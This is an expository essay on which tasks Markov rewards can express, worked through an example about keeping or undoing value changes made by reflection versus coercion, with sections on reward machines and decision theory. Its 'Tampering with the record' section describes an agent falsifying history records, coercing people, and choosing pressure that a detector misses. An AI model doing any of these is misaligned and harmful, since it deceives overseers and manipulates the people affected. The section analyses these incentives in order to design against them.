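If the largest possible ε is above zero, the rewards that achieve it realise the task. If it is zero, no Markov reward does. (The rewards need some upper and lower limit, since doubling them all would double ε.)

The fringe consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. With ten states and three actions there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 policies, but only 20 differ from any given acceptable policy in a single state. The procedure can ignore unacceptable policies outside the fringe because changing one action at a time can turn any policy into an optimal one without ever lowering its value. Such a sequence of changes can't lead from an acceptable policy to an unacceptable one, because it would have to pass through a fringe policy, which has a lower value.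 So some optimal policy is acceptable. A sequence from an unacceptable policy to that optimum must include a fringe policy, so the starting policy is no better than that fringe policy and therefore worse than every acceptable one.

In the four-path example both unacceptable policies are on the fringe, and after cancelling equal terms the two inequalities become

γ r(undo) + ε ≤ γ r(keep)

γ r(keep) + ε ≤ γ r(undo)

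Adding them gives 2ε ≤ 0, so the procedure correctly finds no reward.

For the two kinds of order, the procedure needs one constraint for each comparison Alice makes. Its running time is polynomial, which means that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. That size includes the length of Alice's list, which can be enormous if she ranks every policy. The running time is polynomial only if the rewards can take any value. If Alice may use only 0 and 1, finding a reward that matches an order on policies is NP-hard, and nobody knows an efficient method for NP-hard problems.

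Alice also needs to know which environment Bob will act in. Abel and colleagues describe two environments between which the labels of two actions, "stay" and "switch", are swapped. A reward on states can realise a certain task in either environment, but no single reward on states works in both, because the task means staying in a different state in each.

### How common inexpressible tasks are

Abel and colleagues also ran the procedure on random sets of acceptable policies. Their standard environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and randomly chosen transition probabilities, and the standard task had two acceptable policies. They varied the numbers of states, actions and acceptable policies, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, and how much the acceptable policies differed. They tested 200 tasks at each setting. At nearly every setting, some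 tasks were inexpressible. The expressible share fell as the number of acceptable policies rose and, most strikingly, as those policies became less alike. Clearly more tasks were expressible under the looser standard than under the strict one.

A later theorem makes it possible to calculate some of these shares. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that a set of policies can be exactly the optimal set for some Markov reward if and only if it comes from listing the permitted actions in each state and letting the agent choose freely from each list. Four states and three actions allow 81 deterministic policies. If Bob visits every state whatever he does, the strict standard gives:

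| Acceptable policies | Possible tasks | Expressible tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 81 | 100% |
| 2 | 3,240 | 324 | 10% |
| 3 | 85,320 | 108 | about 0.1% |

Two acceptable policies must agree in every state but one. If they differ in two states, choosing freely from the lists also permits their mixtures. For example, allowing "reflect, keep" and "coerce, undo" also allows "reflect, undo" and "coerce, keep".

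These percentages don't measure how often reward fails in practice, since people don't pick tasks at random. Abel and colleagues also warn that the trends may depend on the environments they chose. The finding about unlike policies is more useful for process preferences, because someone who wants the second step to suit the first will accept policies that differ in both steps.

In another experiment, Abel and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn from a reward the procedure produced. They used the grid with the fire, where Bob slipped sideways on 35% of his moves, and counted two very cautious policies as acceptable. Both policies never step towards the fire and rely on slips to get past it. Over 50 runs of 250 short episodes, a standard learning algorithm quickly found an acceptable policy with the designed reward. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the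 algorithm fell slightly short of a perfect match. Abel and colleagues point out that the designed reward had an advantage because it already contained a great deal of knowledge about the right behaviour.

### Rewarding the right actions directly

When only one policy π* is acceptable, Alice doesn't need a linear program. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give a reward that always makes it optimal:

R(s,a) = 1 if a = π*(s), and −1 otherwise

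Bob receives the maximum reward at every step if he follows π*, and less whenever he departs from it. Skalse and Abate remark that the problem is "rather trivial" if expressing a task means only this.

To get "reflect, keep", Alice sets the rewards for "reflect" and "keep" to 1 and those for "coerce" and "undo" to −1. Bob will then reflect and keep the result. But if Bob meets Tomas, whom other people have already coerced, he will keep that result too, because "keep" still earns 1. Swapping the rewards for "keep" and "undo" would fix this for Tomas, but Bob would then also undo what Ines reached by reflection.

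The construction needs a single right action in each state, but "keep after reflection, undo after coercion" requires two different actions in B. When someone else decides the first step, Alice can't put this plan on her list, because every policy on the list has one action for B. Accepting both "keep" and "undo" would allow Bob to get both cases wrong. She can state what she wants as an order on histories, but that order includes the two comparisons that no Markov reward satisfies.

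Alice also has to know the right action in every state before she can write the reward down. Bowling and colleagues raise a similar objection to defining goals by behaviour, which they say leaves the agent little to work out beyond carrying out the policy. People who care how values change are often unsure what to do in a particular case, such as a conversion that followed years of gentle pressure from a spouse. They would want help applying their preference, but a reward that copies a finished policy requires them to have applied it already.

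The construction also doesn't rank mistakes sensibly. Skalse and Abate stress that agents in complex environments often fail to find an optimal policy, so the order of the suboptimal policies matters. With Alice's rewards and no discounting, "reflect, undo" and "coerce, keep" tie at 0, and "coerce, undo" comes last at −2. Someone who wants coerced changes undone would put "coerce, keep" last.

### What later work changed

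Abel and colleagues (2021) gave counterexamples and a test for individual tasks, but no general description of the tasks that a Markov reward cannot express. Skalse and Abate's theorem about free choice gives one for sets of optimal policies. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives another for the looser standard. It treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are its values of ρ. A single reward with a pass mark can separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones if and only if no weighted average of the acceptable points is also a weighted average of the unacceptable points. The four-path example fails this condition because each pair of policies uses every action half the time, so the two pairs have the same midpoint.

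Miura also showed that several rewards, each with its own pass mark, can pick out any set of deterministic policies, provided that no unacceptable policy has the same ρ as an acceptable one. For Alice's list, two rewards are enough. The first gives a point for "coerce" and a point for "keep", with a pass mark of 1. The second subtracts a point for each, with a pass mark of −1. A policy passes both tests only if it scores exactly 1 on the first reward, and the only deterministic policies that do are "reflect, keep" and "coerce, undo". However, a policy that chooses each action with probability ½ also scores 1 on average, and half the time it produces a history that Alice rejects. Its ρ is the midpoint of those of the two acceptable policies, so further rewards can't exclude it without also excluding one of them.

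Skalse and Abate proved that one reward can replace several in ranking all policies, including randomised ones, only if the ranking follows a weighted sum of the separate rewards. This rules out another process preference, held by someone who gives avoiding coercion absolute priority and considers the resulting values only to break ties. However heavily a weighted sum penalises coercion, better values will outweigh a small enough increase in the chance of it.

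*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective, including Markov reward. Bowling and colleagues explain that the exclusive-or counterexample violates their fifth axiom because the better action in one state depends on the action taken in the other. They add that Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent*, resolved it with a simple procedure for constructing new states. This suggests a use for the 2021 test that Abel, Dabney and colleagues mention in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*. When the test finds no reward, the state description may omit something the task depends on. In the four-path example, it omits how the person came to have values B.

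## Adding a record of the past to the state

The obvious remedy is to put the missing fact into the state. In place of a single state with values B, the model gets two: "B by reflection", which follows "reflect", and "B by coercion", which follows "coerce". Keeping B after reflection and keeping it after coercion are now different steps, so they can have different rewards:

| State | Reward for "keep" | Reward for "undo" |
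|---|---|---|
| B by reflection | 10 | 6 |
| B by coercion | 2 | 5 |

If "reflect" and "coerce" both have a reward of 0, the rewards in the four histories add up to 10, 6, 2 and 5. These are the utilities of someone who wants to keep changes made through reflection and undo changes made through coercion. The proof that no sum of step rewards could produce these utilities assumed that "keep" has the same reward on both routes, which is no longer true. A state that includes a record of relevant past events is called an augmented state, and this reward function is Markov with respect to the augmented state. The policy "keep after reflection, undo after coercion" is now memoryless too, because the current state includes which route the person took.

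Even a reward that depends only on the state is enough if the record remains in the state after the second step. Suppose arriving in a state earns 5 for B by reflection, 1 for A after reflection, 1 for B by coercion and 4 for A after coercion. The histories that end in these four states then earn 5 + 5 = 10, 5 + 1 = 6, 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + 4 = 5, respectively.

A Markovian reward function can depend on whether someone's values changed by coercion, as long as the model's state keeps a record of it. This holds even if philosophers dispute whether that fact belongs in a description of the person's present situation.

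### The value of one bit

The record has two possible values, so it takes one bit. When a fair coin decides the route, remembering the route raises the best average by 1.5, from 6 to 7.5.

More generally, let p be the probability of coercion. An agent without the bit earns 10 − 8p on average if it always keeps the change and 6 − p if it always undoes it. An agent with the bit earns 10 − 5p. If p is below 4/7, an agent without the bit should always keep the change, and adding the bit gains it 3 points for each coerced change, or 3p on average. If p is above 4/7, it should always undo the change, and the bit gains it 4 points for each reflected change, or 4(1 − p) on average. The gain peaks at about 1.7 when p is 4/7 and falls to zero when only one of the routes ever occurs.

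### Recording the whole history

One bit is enough here because the four utilities depend on a single fact about the past. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) proves that some augmented state works for every history utility. The paper studies AI systems that assist people whose preferences change, sometimes because of the system's actions. In its model, a person's cognitive state θ includes everything that affects how they evaluate events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, so a person may score the same event differently before and after a change. Someone has to decide which scores count, and a history utility U(ξ) expresses that decision.

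The theorem takes U(ξ) as given. For every U(ξ), there is an ordinary Markov decision process in which exactly the same policies are optimal. Each state of the new process is the entire history so far:

s₀, θ₀, a₀, …, sₜ, θₜ

Each step appends the action and its result to this list. The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it is U(ξ). This reward is Markov because the current state contains everything U(ξ) depends on, and the length of the list shows which step is the last. Every history then has a return of U(ξ), so every policy has the same expected value as before.

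In the four-path example, this construction gives a reward of 0 for the first step and 10, 6, 2 or 5 for the second, as in the table above. The history-dependent reward that Bowling and colleagues describe has the same total but spreads it over the steps. Discounting would not affect the theorem, because all the histories have the same length and their final rewards would shrink by the same factor.

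Adding only the current θ to the state would not be enough, because it is the same for Ines and Tomas. Carroll and colleagues point out that the current θ is all the memory an agent needs if each event is scored by how much the person values it at the time, but they doubt that this is the right thing to maximise.

Recording the whole history in the state makes the number of states grow exponentially with the number of steps. With ten ordinary states and four actions, if any action can lead to any state, each step multiplies the number of possible histories by 4 × 10 = 40. There are ten possible starting states, so there are 10 × 40¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷, histories of ten steps. Examining them all at a billion per second would take more than three years. Adding only one bit to the ordinary state gives 20 states.

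### How little memory is enough

Carroll and colleagues left to future work which history utilities need only part of the history in the state. Haskell, whose theory of history-dependent preferences appeared earlier as an example of dynamic consistency, answers the closely related question of which histories a model can treat as the same.

The test works backwards from the end of a finite process. Two complete histories are equivalent if they have the same utility. Two unfinished histories are equivalent if they meet three conditions:

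- They end in the same physical state.
- The person is indifferent between them whenever the same plan follows both.
- They remain equivalent after any further step that is the same for both.

The last condition matters because a person can be indifferent between two pasts today but not tomorrow. One past might make life better than the other if tomorrow is sunny and worse if it rains, with the two effects cancelling out on average. Once the person had seen the weather, they would no longer be indifferent, so a state that merged the two pasts would give the wrong values.

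Each group of equivalent histories becomes one augmented state. Haskell proves that this is the smallest memory that supports a correct step-by-step evaluation. Any adequate memory must track the physical state, give every plan its correct value and be updatable one step at a time. If such a memory merges two histories, they must end in the same physical state and have the same value under every common plan, and they must stay merged after every common step. The two histories therefore pass the test, so no adequate memory can merge histories that the test keeps apart.

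In the four-path example, the only pasts to compare are "reflect" and "coerce". For someone who cares only about the resulting values, "keep" is worth 10 and "undo" is worth 6 after either past, so the test merges the two pasts. For someone who wants coerced changes undone, "keep" is worth 10 after "reflect" but only 2 after "coerce", so the test separates them and we get the one-bit record again.

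The result is less expected for someone who treats coercion as a one-off cost, with utilities 10, 6, 5 and 1. Keeping is better than undoing by 4 points on both routes, so an agent can choose well without any memory. But "keep" is worth 10 after reflection and 5 after coercion, so the person isn't indifferent between the two pasts, and the test separates them. This is because it compares how good whole lives are, and a past cost makes a life worse even when it has no bearing on what to do next. The smallest memory therefore depends on what the memory is for. This table gives the number of different states with values B that each purpose requires:

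| Preference | To give every history its value (Haskell) | To write utility as a sum of Markov rewards | To choose between "keep" and "undo" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the resulting values matter | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coercion is a one-off cost | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Life after coercion counts half | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Reflected changes should stand, coerced ones should not | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Some of these extra states disappear if we score outcomes differently. Haskell starts from a separate ranking for each date, and later rankings don't have to include a loss that has already happened. Suppose we subtract 5 points when the coercion happens and leave them out of every later evaluation. "Keep" is then worth 10 and "undo" 6 on both routes, so the test merges the routes. Ordinary discounted utility, which Haskell lists among the cases that need no memory, works this way. The same method works for the view that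 life after coercion counts half, if the halving applies only when someone evaluates the future from before the coercion. It doesn't work for someone who wants coerced changes undone. For that person, "keep" ranks above "undo" on one route and below it on the other, so no scoring method can give the two actions the same values on both routes.

For a plain sum of rewards, two pasts that end in the same state at the same time can share an augmented state if the difference in utility between any two futures is the same after both. Pasts that differ only by a one-off penalty satisfy this rule, because the penalty lowers the utility of every future by the same amount.

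Haskell's theorem requires the person's ranking of histories and plans to be complete, transitive, continuous and dynamically consistent. Consuming more now must be better if the future is equally good, and the ranking of risky futures must not depend on how much the person consumes now. Every risky future must also have an available certain future that is exactly as good. These conditions suit economics, where actions are amounts of consumption. "Reflect" and "coerce" aren't amounts, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the four-path example, but we can still apply the test and check the result by hand.

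We can use the merged states to make choices only if the merged histories also leave the same actions open. Suppose the group that coerced Tomas also took his savings, so he can't afford to leave. He has fewer options than Ines, and the state has to record this even if nobody's preferences depend on it.

### Reward machines

Haskell's test requires the value of every history, which a designer rarely has. A more practical method is to specify the memory directly as a reward machine. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines this as a finite set of machine states connected by arrows, where each state has its own Markov reward function. A separate labelling function identifies which events from a list occurred at each step in the world, and the machine then follows the matching arrow.

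Their simplest example is a robot that delivers coffee to an office. In the first machine state the robot earns nothing. Picking up coffee moves the machine to the second state, where the robot earns 1 for reaching the office.

Two machine states are also enough for the four-path example:

```
                            coerce
  start --> [ NOT COERCED ] -------> [ COERCED ]
              keep: 10                 keep: 2
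              undo: 6                  undo: 5
                            <-------
                              undo
```

"Reflect" and "coerce" have a reward of 0, and the machine stays in its current state unless an arrow applies. The starting point and the change through reflection share a machine state because the person's values already distinguish them.

The arrow from right to left makes no difference in a two-step process, but it would in a longer one. If someone restored Tomas's old values and he later returned to religious devotion through his own reading, a machine without that arrow would still reward undoing the change. With the arrow, the record covers only his latest change. Once a designer has decided which other events should count, they could add arrows for those too, such as when a coerced person later examines their values and endorses them.

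Toro Icarte and colleagues show that pairing each state of the world with each machine state gives an ordinary Markov decision process, in which every policy has the same expected return as before. Ten world states and two machine states make the 20 augmented states mentioned above. Standard learning algorithms work on these augmented states without modification.

A finite machine can tell histories apart only by a finite set of regular expressions, which are patterns such as "coercion at some point, and no undoing since", so it can't count without limit. Someone who thinks each episode of coercion halves the value of the life after it might want an unlimited count, because the halvings compound and a plain sum of rewards then has to depend on the number of episodes so far. Counting up to N episodes takes N + 1 machine states. A human life contains a limited number of such episodes, so a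 larger finite machine is enough.

*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a stack, a memory that can grow without limit but gives access to the latest entry first, so the machine can express strictly more tasks. It would suit someone whose values others have pushed from A to B, then to C and then to D, and who wants the changes undone in reverse order, however many there are. The agent may need to see the whole stack to do this well, because a policy that uses only part of it will generally earn less reward.

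Other recent work relaxes the assumption that rewards and events are exact. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, allow rewards to vary at random, as when a miner sells ore at fluctuating prices. A method that assumes exact rewards may find no machine that fits such data, or may build a huge one that treats every fluctuation as a rule. Their algorithm instead learns a machine whose arrows carry probability distributions over rewards. It must be given a bound on the noise, and its guarantee holds only if no reward's range lies entirely inside the range of another reward with a different average. The guarantee would not hold if people rated undoing a coerced change between 4.9 and 5.1, and undoing a reflected one between 3 and 9 with an average of 6, because the first range lies inside the second.

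*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* removes the need for a labelling function, which an expert would otherwise have to write for each environment and task. The arrows in its machines instead carry numerical conditions on the environment's state. For value change, a condition might be "fewer than two conversations with outsiders this month". One version of its learning algorithm can learn these conditions from templates. The approach helps only if the signs of coercion appear as numbers in the state when the coercion happens.

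*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces true-or-false events with degrees between 0 and 1. Its monitors have registers that can store, for example, the highest degree of an event so far. This seems closer to real coercion, which ranges from mild pressure to threats. Suppose that as coercion rises from 0 to 1, the utility of "keep" falls linearly from 10 to 2 and the utility of "undo" falls linearly from 6 to 5. At degree x, "keep" is worth 10 − 8x and "undo" is worth 6 − x, so undoing becomes better once x exceeds 4/7. Adalat and Belardinelli prove that a memoryless policy is enough once the states of the world and the monitor are combined. In this example, the combined state has to include the number in the register, so the record is no longer a single bit.

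### Letting the agent learn what to remember

A designer could also give the agent a neural network with a memory and hope that it learns to store the right fact. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen tested this in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026), using a task much like the four-path example. The agent had to look at an object near its starting point, remember it, and later take the correct one of two turnings. It could see only a small area around itself, so it had to search for the object. After 20 million steps of training, three of the five types of memory network did no better than chance. An extra reward for seeing new things raised the success rates of those three by 0.42 to 0.48.

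The other two networks learned the task without this help, so the failure isn't inevitable. But the result suggests a practical problem with rewarding an agent only for its final decision to keep or undo the change. The agent may never learn to investigate how the change came about, and then it would have no record of the cause to use in its decision.

In a second task, the agent had to discover an invisible path and remember it. One network succeeded 16% of the time when it was rewarded only for reaching the end, and 75% of the time when it was also rewarded for each step of progress along the path. When it was rewarded equally often for going back over familiar ground, it succeeded 7% of the time. Frequent rewards seem to help only if earning them requires the memory that the task needs.

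### Detecting coercion

All these methods need something that detects coercion. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) points out that most methods for learning reward machines assume a perfect detector. Detection errors lead these methods to learn the wrong machine. An agent that already has the right machine has a similar problem. *RM-VLM* (2026), which detects events with an AI model that interprets images, warns that policies can do significantly worse if the agent treats the machine state as certain when the labels are noisy.

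In the four-path example, suppose a detector flags 80% of coerced changes and 10% of reflected ones, and each route occurs half the time. An agent that undoes flagged changes and keeps the rest earns 7.0 on average, between the 6 it could earn with no detector and the 7.5 it could earn with a perfect one.

Now suppose that only 5% of changes come from coercion. The detector correctly flags 4% of all changes and wrongly flags 9.5%, so about 70% of flagged changes came from reflection. An agent that trusts the flag earns 9.34, while one that ignores it and keeps every change earns 9.6. Using the record lowers the agent's reward here because the agent undoes too many changes like Ines's.

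Both papers replace the definite machine state with a belief, which assigns a probability to each machine state. The agent updates this belief with each observation, using the detector's error rates. In the example, the agent should undo a change only if the probability of coercion is above 4/7. One flag raises this probability from 5% to only about 30%, but a second flag with independent errors would raise it to about 77%, which is enough to justify undoing the change. Parac and colleagues found that an agent that used such beliefs and learned the machine as it went along did about as well as agents given machines written by hand, and better than agents that relied on a neural network's memory.

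These methods assume that errors are random and occur at stable rates, which is unlikely to hold for coercion. A group like the one that threatened Tomas has a strong reason to hide what it did. It can look for forms of pressure that the detector misses, and it can teach him to say that he chose freely. The 80% detection rate would then be an estimate from cases that nobody tried to hide. If the detector misses all the hidden cases, they will be recorded as "reflection", and no later calculation can correct those records without other evidence. Putting the whole history in the state doesn't solve this problem, because a real agent can store only what it has observed. Deciding what the detector should look for is a harder problem, because it depends on what makes a change coerced.

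### Tampering with the record

The agent may also interfere with the record. With the rewards in the first table, it can earn at most 10 when the record reads "reflection" and 5 when it reads "coercion". Suppose the agent can change "coercion" to "reflection" for a penalty of 1. If it meets Tomas, it can undo the change in his values and earn 5, or it can falsify his record, leave him with the values the group gave him, and earn 9. It will therefore falsify the record.

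The agent may also have a reason to coerce people itself. Suppose reflection takes time and effort worth 3 points, while coercion takes none. Reflecting and keeping the result earns 10 − 3 = 7. Coercing, falsifying the record and keeping the result earns 10 − 1 = 9, although the person whose preferences these rewards are meant to express values keeping a coerced change at only 2. Adding the record has made the agent's behaviour worse, because under the simpler rewards, which use no record and treat coercion as a one-off penalty, it would have chosen reflection, for 7 points against 5.

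Carroll and colleagues' theorem still holds when an agent can falsify its records, because the theorem's states contain the history as it actually happened. The falsification would be part of that history, so U(ξ) could penalize it. A real agent has only files, sensor readings and other people's reports as evidence of the past, and it can affect all of these. Keeping a reward machine where the agent can't reach it prevents direct editing, but the agent can still influence the events that the labelling function detects.

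A different choice of rewards removes part of the incentive. We can charge 5 points for "coerce" at the moment it happens, and raise both rewards in the coerced state by 5:

| | First step | Then "keep" | Then "undo" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflect | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Coerce | −5 | 7 | 10 |

The rewards in the four histories still add up to 10, 6, 2 and 5. But the best reward in the second step is now 10 whatever the record contains, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. An agent that meets Tomas earns 10 by undoing the change and only 9 by falsifying his record and keeping the change. An agent that controls both steps earns 7 by reflecting, 5 by coercing and undoing, and 4 by coercing and falsifying the record, so it reflects. The two reward functions give the same total for every history in the original example and differ only on histories that include tampering, where a designer needs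 to be careful.

This works only if the detector detects the coercion when it happens. Otherwise, the agent avoids the penalty, the change is recorded as "reflection" from the start, and keeping it earns the full 10 points. If the detector misses an act of coercion with probability m, coercing earns 5 + 5m points on average, which is more than the 7 points for reflecting when m is above 0.4. An agent that can choose between several ways of pressuring someone will look for one that the detector misses more than 40% of the time.

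## Whether the past counts as part of an outcome

Carroll and colleagues' theorem shows that a Markov reward can express any preference about value change if the designer may define the state as the whole history. But this result is trivial, because it stretches the definition of a state to include everything the preference could depend on.

Economists and philosophers have argued about the same move for decades, usually by asking what an "outcome" includes. In decision theory, agents rank outcomes, but the theory doesn't specify whether "Tomas is devout" and "Tomas is devout because a group threatened him" are one outcome or two.

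### Culmination outcomes and comprehensive outcomes

The economist Amartya Sen distinguished two kinds of outcome in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997). A culmination outcome is how things stand at the end. A comprehensive outcome also includes the process that led there, such as who did the choosing. In one of Sen's examples, a guest at a garden party would be delighted to sit in the most comfortable chair if the host insisted, but doesn't rush for it when free to sit anywhere, and ends up in a worse one. If all that matters is who sits where, the guest has passed up something they prefer. But if the process counts, being given the good chair and grabbing it are different outcomes, and the guest took the best option available.

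In the four-path example, the culmination outcomes are A and B, and the comprehensive outcomes are the four histories. Someone who wants to keep value changes that came from reflection and undo coerced ones can rank the histories, but can't rank A and B by themselves. On Sen's view, this person is still maximising, as the guest is.

### Broome's rule for telling outcomes apart

Someone has to decide how much of the process leading to an outcome counts as part of it. The philosopher John Broome showed in *Weighing Goods* (1991) what goes wrong if nobody does. In his example, Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because turning down mountaineering to stay at home would be cowardly. Each preference makes sense, yet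 together they form a cycle, which decision theory forbids.

The circle in Maurice's preferences disappears if staying home counts as two outcomes, one cowardly and one not. He then ranks staying home without cowardice first, followed by Rome, the mountains and staying home as a coward. But anyone with circular preferences can split outcomes this way. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, describes an investor, Herb, who cares only about returns and yet picks Fiat over Renault, Renault over Volkswagen and Volkswagen over Fiat. Herb can remove the circle by claiming that "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes. If every circle can be removed like this, the ban on circular preferences rules nothing out. Memorylessness also rules nothing out if any preference about the past can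 be written into the state.

Broome's remedy is to count two outcomes as different only when some difference between them makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Broome calls such a difference a justifier. Another version lets people distinguish outcomes however they like, but requires them to be indifferent between two outcomes unless there is a justifier between them. Broome's wider theory is about what is good, so its test is whether the difference makes one outcome better than the other.

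"B by reflection" and "B by coercion" differ in whether someone threatened the person into having values B. Preferring the first seems clearly rational, so the rule allows them to be separate states. It doesn't allow separate states for "B, adopted on a Tuesday" and "B, adopted on a Wednesday", so someone who wants to keep Tuesday's conversions and undo Wednesday's can't satisfy memorylessness by adding the weekday to the state. Under this rule, memorylessness excludes some preferences, but a person who wants coerced changes undone still satisfies it.

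Haskell's test depends on what a particular person prefers, so it would include the weekday in the Tuesday enthusiast's states. Broome's rule gives everybody the same states. Someone who doesn't mind how values change can still assign the same reward to two states that differ only in that respect.

But the rule restricts only which distinctions people may draw, not which side of a distinction they may prefer. Once the two states exist, a Markov reward can favour undoing reflected changes and keeping coerced ones just as easily as the reverse. To object to that, we would need a further claim about which preferences are reasonable.

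Applying the rule can also be difficult. Filipović, adapting a worry of the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, imagines that Maurice would spend his day at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. To decide whether feeling silly makes the outcome worse in the relevant way, we need to know whether it is rational for Maurice to treat the outcomes as different, which is what the rule was supposed to determine. Many cases of value change raise the same problem. Suppose Ines would think less of her devotion if she learned that the first book she read about it was a present from someone she now dislikes. It isn't obvious whether the state should include who gave her the book.

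Two other philosophers have tried to avoid judging what is good. James Dreier suggested asking about choices that nobody could face, for instance whether Maurice would prefer home to the mountains if refusing the mountains weren't cowardly. If he wouldn't, his preferences really are circular. Filipović replies that Herb could have the extra preferences this test requires, and his choices would look no less arbitrary. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, argues that a proper description includes everything the person finds relevant, and that evaluating descriptions is a matter for a separate theory. But Herb finds it very relevant which stocks appear side by side, so until someone supplies that theory, Mamou's proposal excludes very little.

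Filipović would rather stop splitting outcomes and accept that the axioms hold only in some domains. On that approach, it is reasonable to require memorylessness of a chess player but not of someone deciding what to do about Tomas. I think this describes the preference more accurately than a redescription that makes it look memoryless. But it doesn't help the designer much, because they still have to choose a state.

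### Consequentialising

Moral philosophers do the same with whole theories. Act-consequentialism holds that an act is permissible if no available alternative has a better outcome. Philosophers consequentialise a rival theory by keeping this formula and changing the ranking of outcomes until it gives the rival's verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* illustrates this with the view that we must obey the Ten Commandments because God wills it. The consequentialist version ranks outcomes in which the agent breaks no commandment above those in which the agent breaks one. This works only if an act's outcome includes everything that would be true if the act took place, including the act itself and whether it compensates the victim of a past injustice. Undoing what the group did to Tomas might be such compensation.

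Douglas Portmore defends the project in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007), arguing that it can accommodate any plausible theory. We take whatever the theory treats as relevant to whether an act is right and make it relevant to how good the outcome is. If a theory holds that nobody may force values on others and that victims are entitled to have the change undone, we rank "coerce, keep" last, as the utilities 10, 6, 2 and 5 already do.

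A simple count of bad events isn't always enough. The encyclopedia discusses someone who could prevent two broken promises by breaking one, and the same problem arises with coercion. Suppose Abe can stop Bert and Carl from each coercing somebody, but only by coercing somebody himself. Many people think he mustn't, yet a reward that subtracts 5 points for each act of coercion favours it, because losing 5 is better than losing 10. Consequentialisers usually respond by letting the ranking depend on who is acting, on the grounds that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. A reward for Abe could subtract 5 for each act of coercion by others and 15 for each of his own. This reward can be Markov, provided the state includes what Bert and Carl are doing, but it isn't the reward we would give a bystander.

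Paul Hurley disagrees with Portmore, arguing in *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* that the strategy fails even for standard theories such as Kant's and Aristotle's. He says that either the redescribed outcomes leave out something the original theory relies on, and the verdicts no longer match, or they include it, and the result is no longer a substantive form of consequentialism. Other critics accept that the verdicts match but object to the explanation. W. D. Ross thought that if breaking a promise is bad, it is bad because it is wrong, so its badness can't be what makes it wrong. Similarly, one might think that "coerce, keep" deserves only 2 points because it wrongs Tomas, so the score can't explain why it is wrong.

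This last objection matters less for rewards than for moral theories. Some consequentialisers believe that outcomes explain right and wrong, but others have purely practical aims. The encyclopedia's example is the philosopher Seth Lazar, who wants to apply decision theory to moral choices under uncertainty. A designer writing a reward likewise needs only the right behaviour. But Hurley's dilemma is more serious for people with practical aims, because they depend on the verdicts matching. If the state leaves out the route, the reward gives the wrong verdict on Ines or on Tomas. If the state includes whatever the verdicts require, we learn very little from the fact that the reward is Markov. In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, S. Andrew Schroeder (2017) treats whether we *should* consequentialise a theory as a more important question than whether we can, and a designer could ask the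 same about adding the past to the state.

### Any behaviour maximises something

A sharper version of this worry comes up in AI safety, where people sometimes argue that a capable AI system will act as if it maximises some utility function and will therefore pursue goals. Rohin Shah objected that every behaviour maximises some utility function, even that of a robot that only twitches. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) discusses this objection and raises the possibility that the twitcher might have refined tastes and care about "whole delicate histories", which an observer couldn't rule out from its movements.

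The four-path example is small enough to check this completely. Let someone else decide between "reflect" and "coerce", and let the agent remember which it was. There are then four rules for choosing between "keep" and "undo". For each rule, we can construct a utility that gives 1 to the histories in which the agent follows the rule and 0 to the others:

| The agent's rule | Reflect, keep | Reflect, undo | Coerce, keep | Coerce, undo |
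|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always undo | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Keep reflected changes, undo coerced ones | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Undo reflected changes, keep coerced ones | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under its own utility, each rule is the only one that always earns 1. That includes the last rule, which takes away the values Ines worked out for herself and leaves Tomas with the ones the group gave him. So if we know only that an agent maximises some utility over histories, we can't rule out any of the four. We learn much more if we know that it maximises a Markov reward on a state without the record, because no such reward makes either of the last two rules the only optimal rule.

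The objection applies to the claim that an agent maximises *some* history utility, but not to the claim that it maximises a particular one. Someone who specifies the utilities 10, 6, 2 and 5 in advance is predicting that the agent will keep reflected changes and undo coerced ones. So a preference about how values change isn't empty merely because it concerns histories.

### When value attaches only to the end

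A toy coherence theorem shows how much more we can learn when utility can't depend on the whole history. It assumes that every action has a deterministic result, the agent can see the current state and the time, and only the final state has value.

Suppose an agent can move to either X or Y from each of two states, and it moves to X from one and to Y from the other. The first choice is optimal only if the best final state it can reach from X is at least as good as the best it can reach from Y. The second is optimal only if the reverse is true, so the two final states must be equally good. Each inconsistency of this kind forces two final states to have the same value, and for some policies these equalities link every final state to every other. Such a policy is optimal only if all final states are equally good, in which case every other policy is optimal too. One example is the policy of always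 staying in the current state when the agent could move to any other, which is optimal only if every state is at least as good as all the others.

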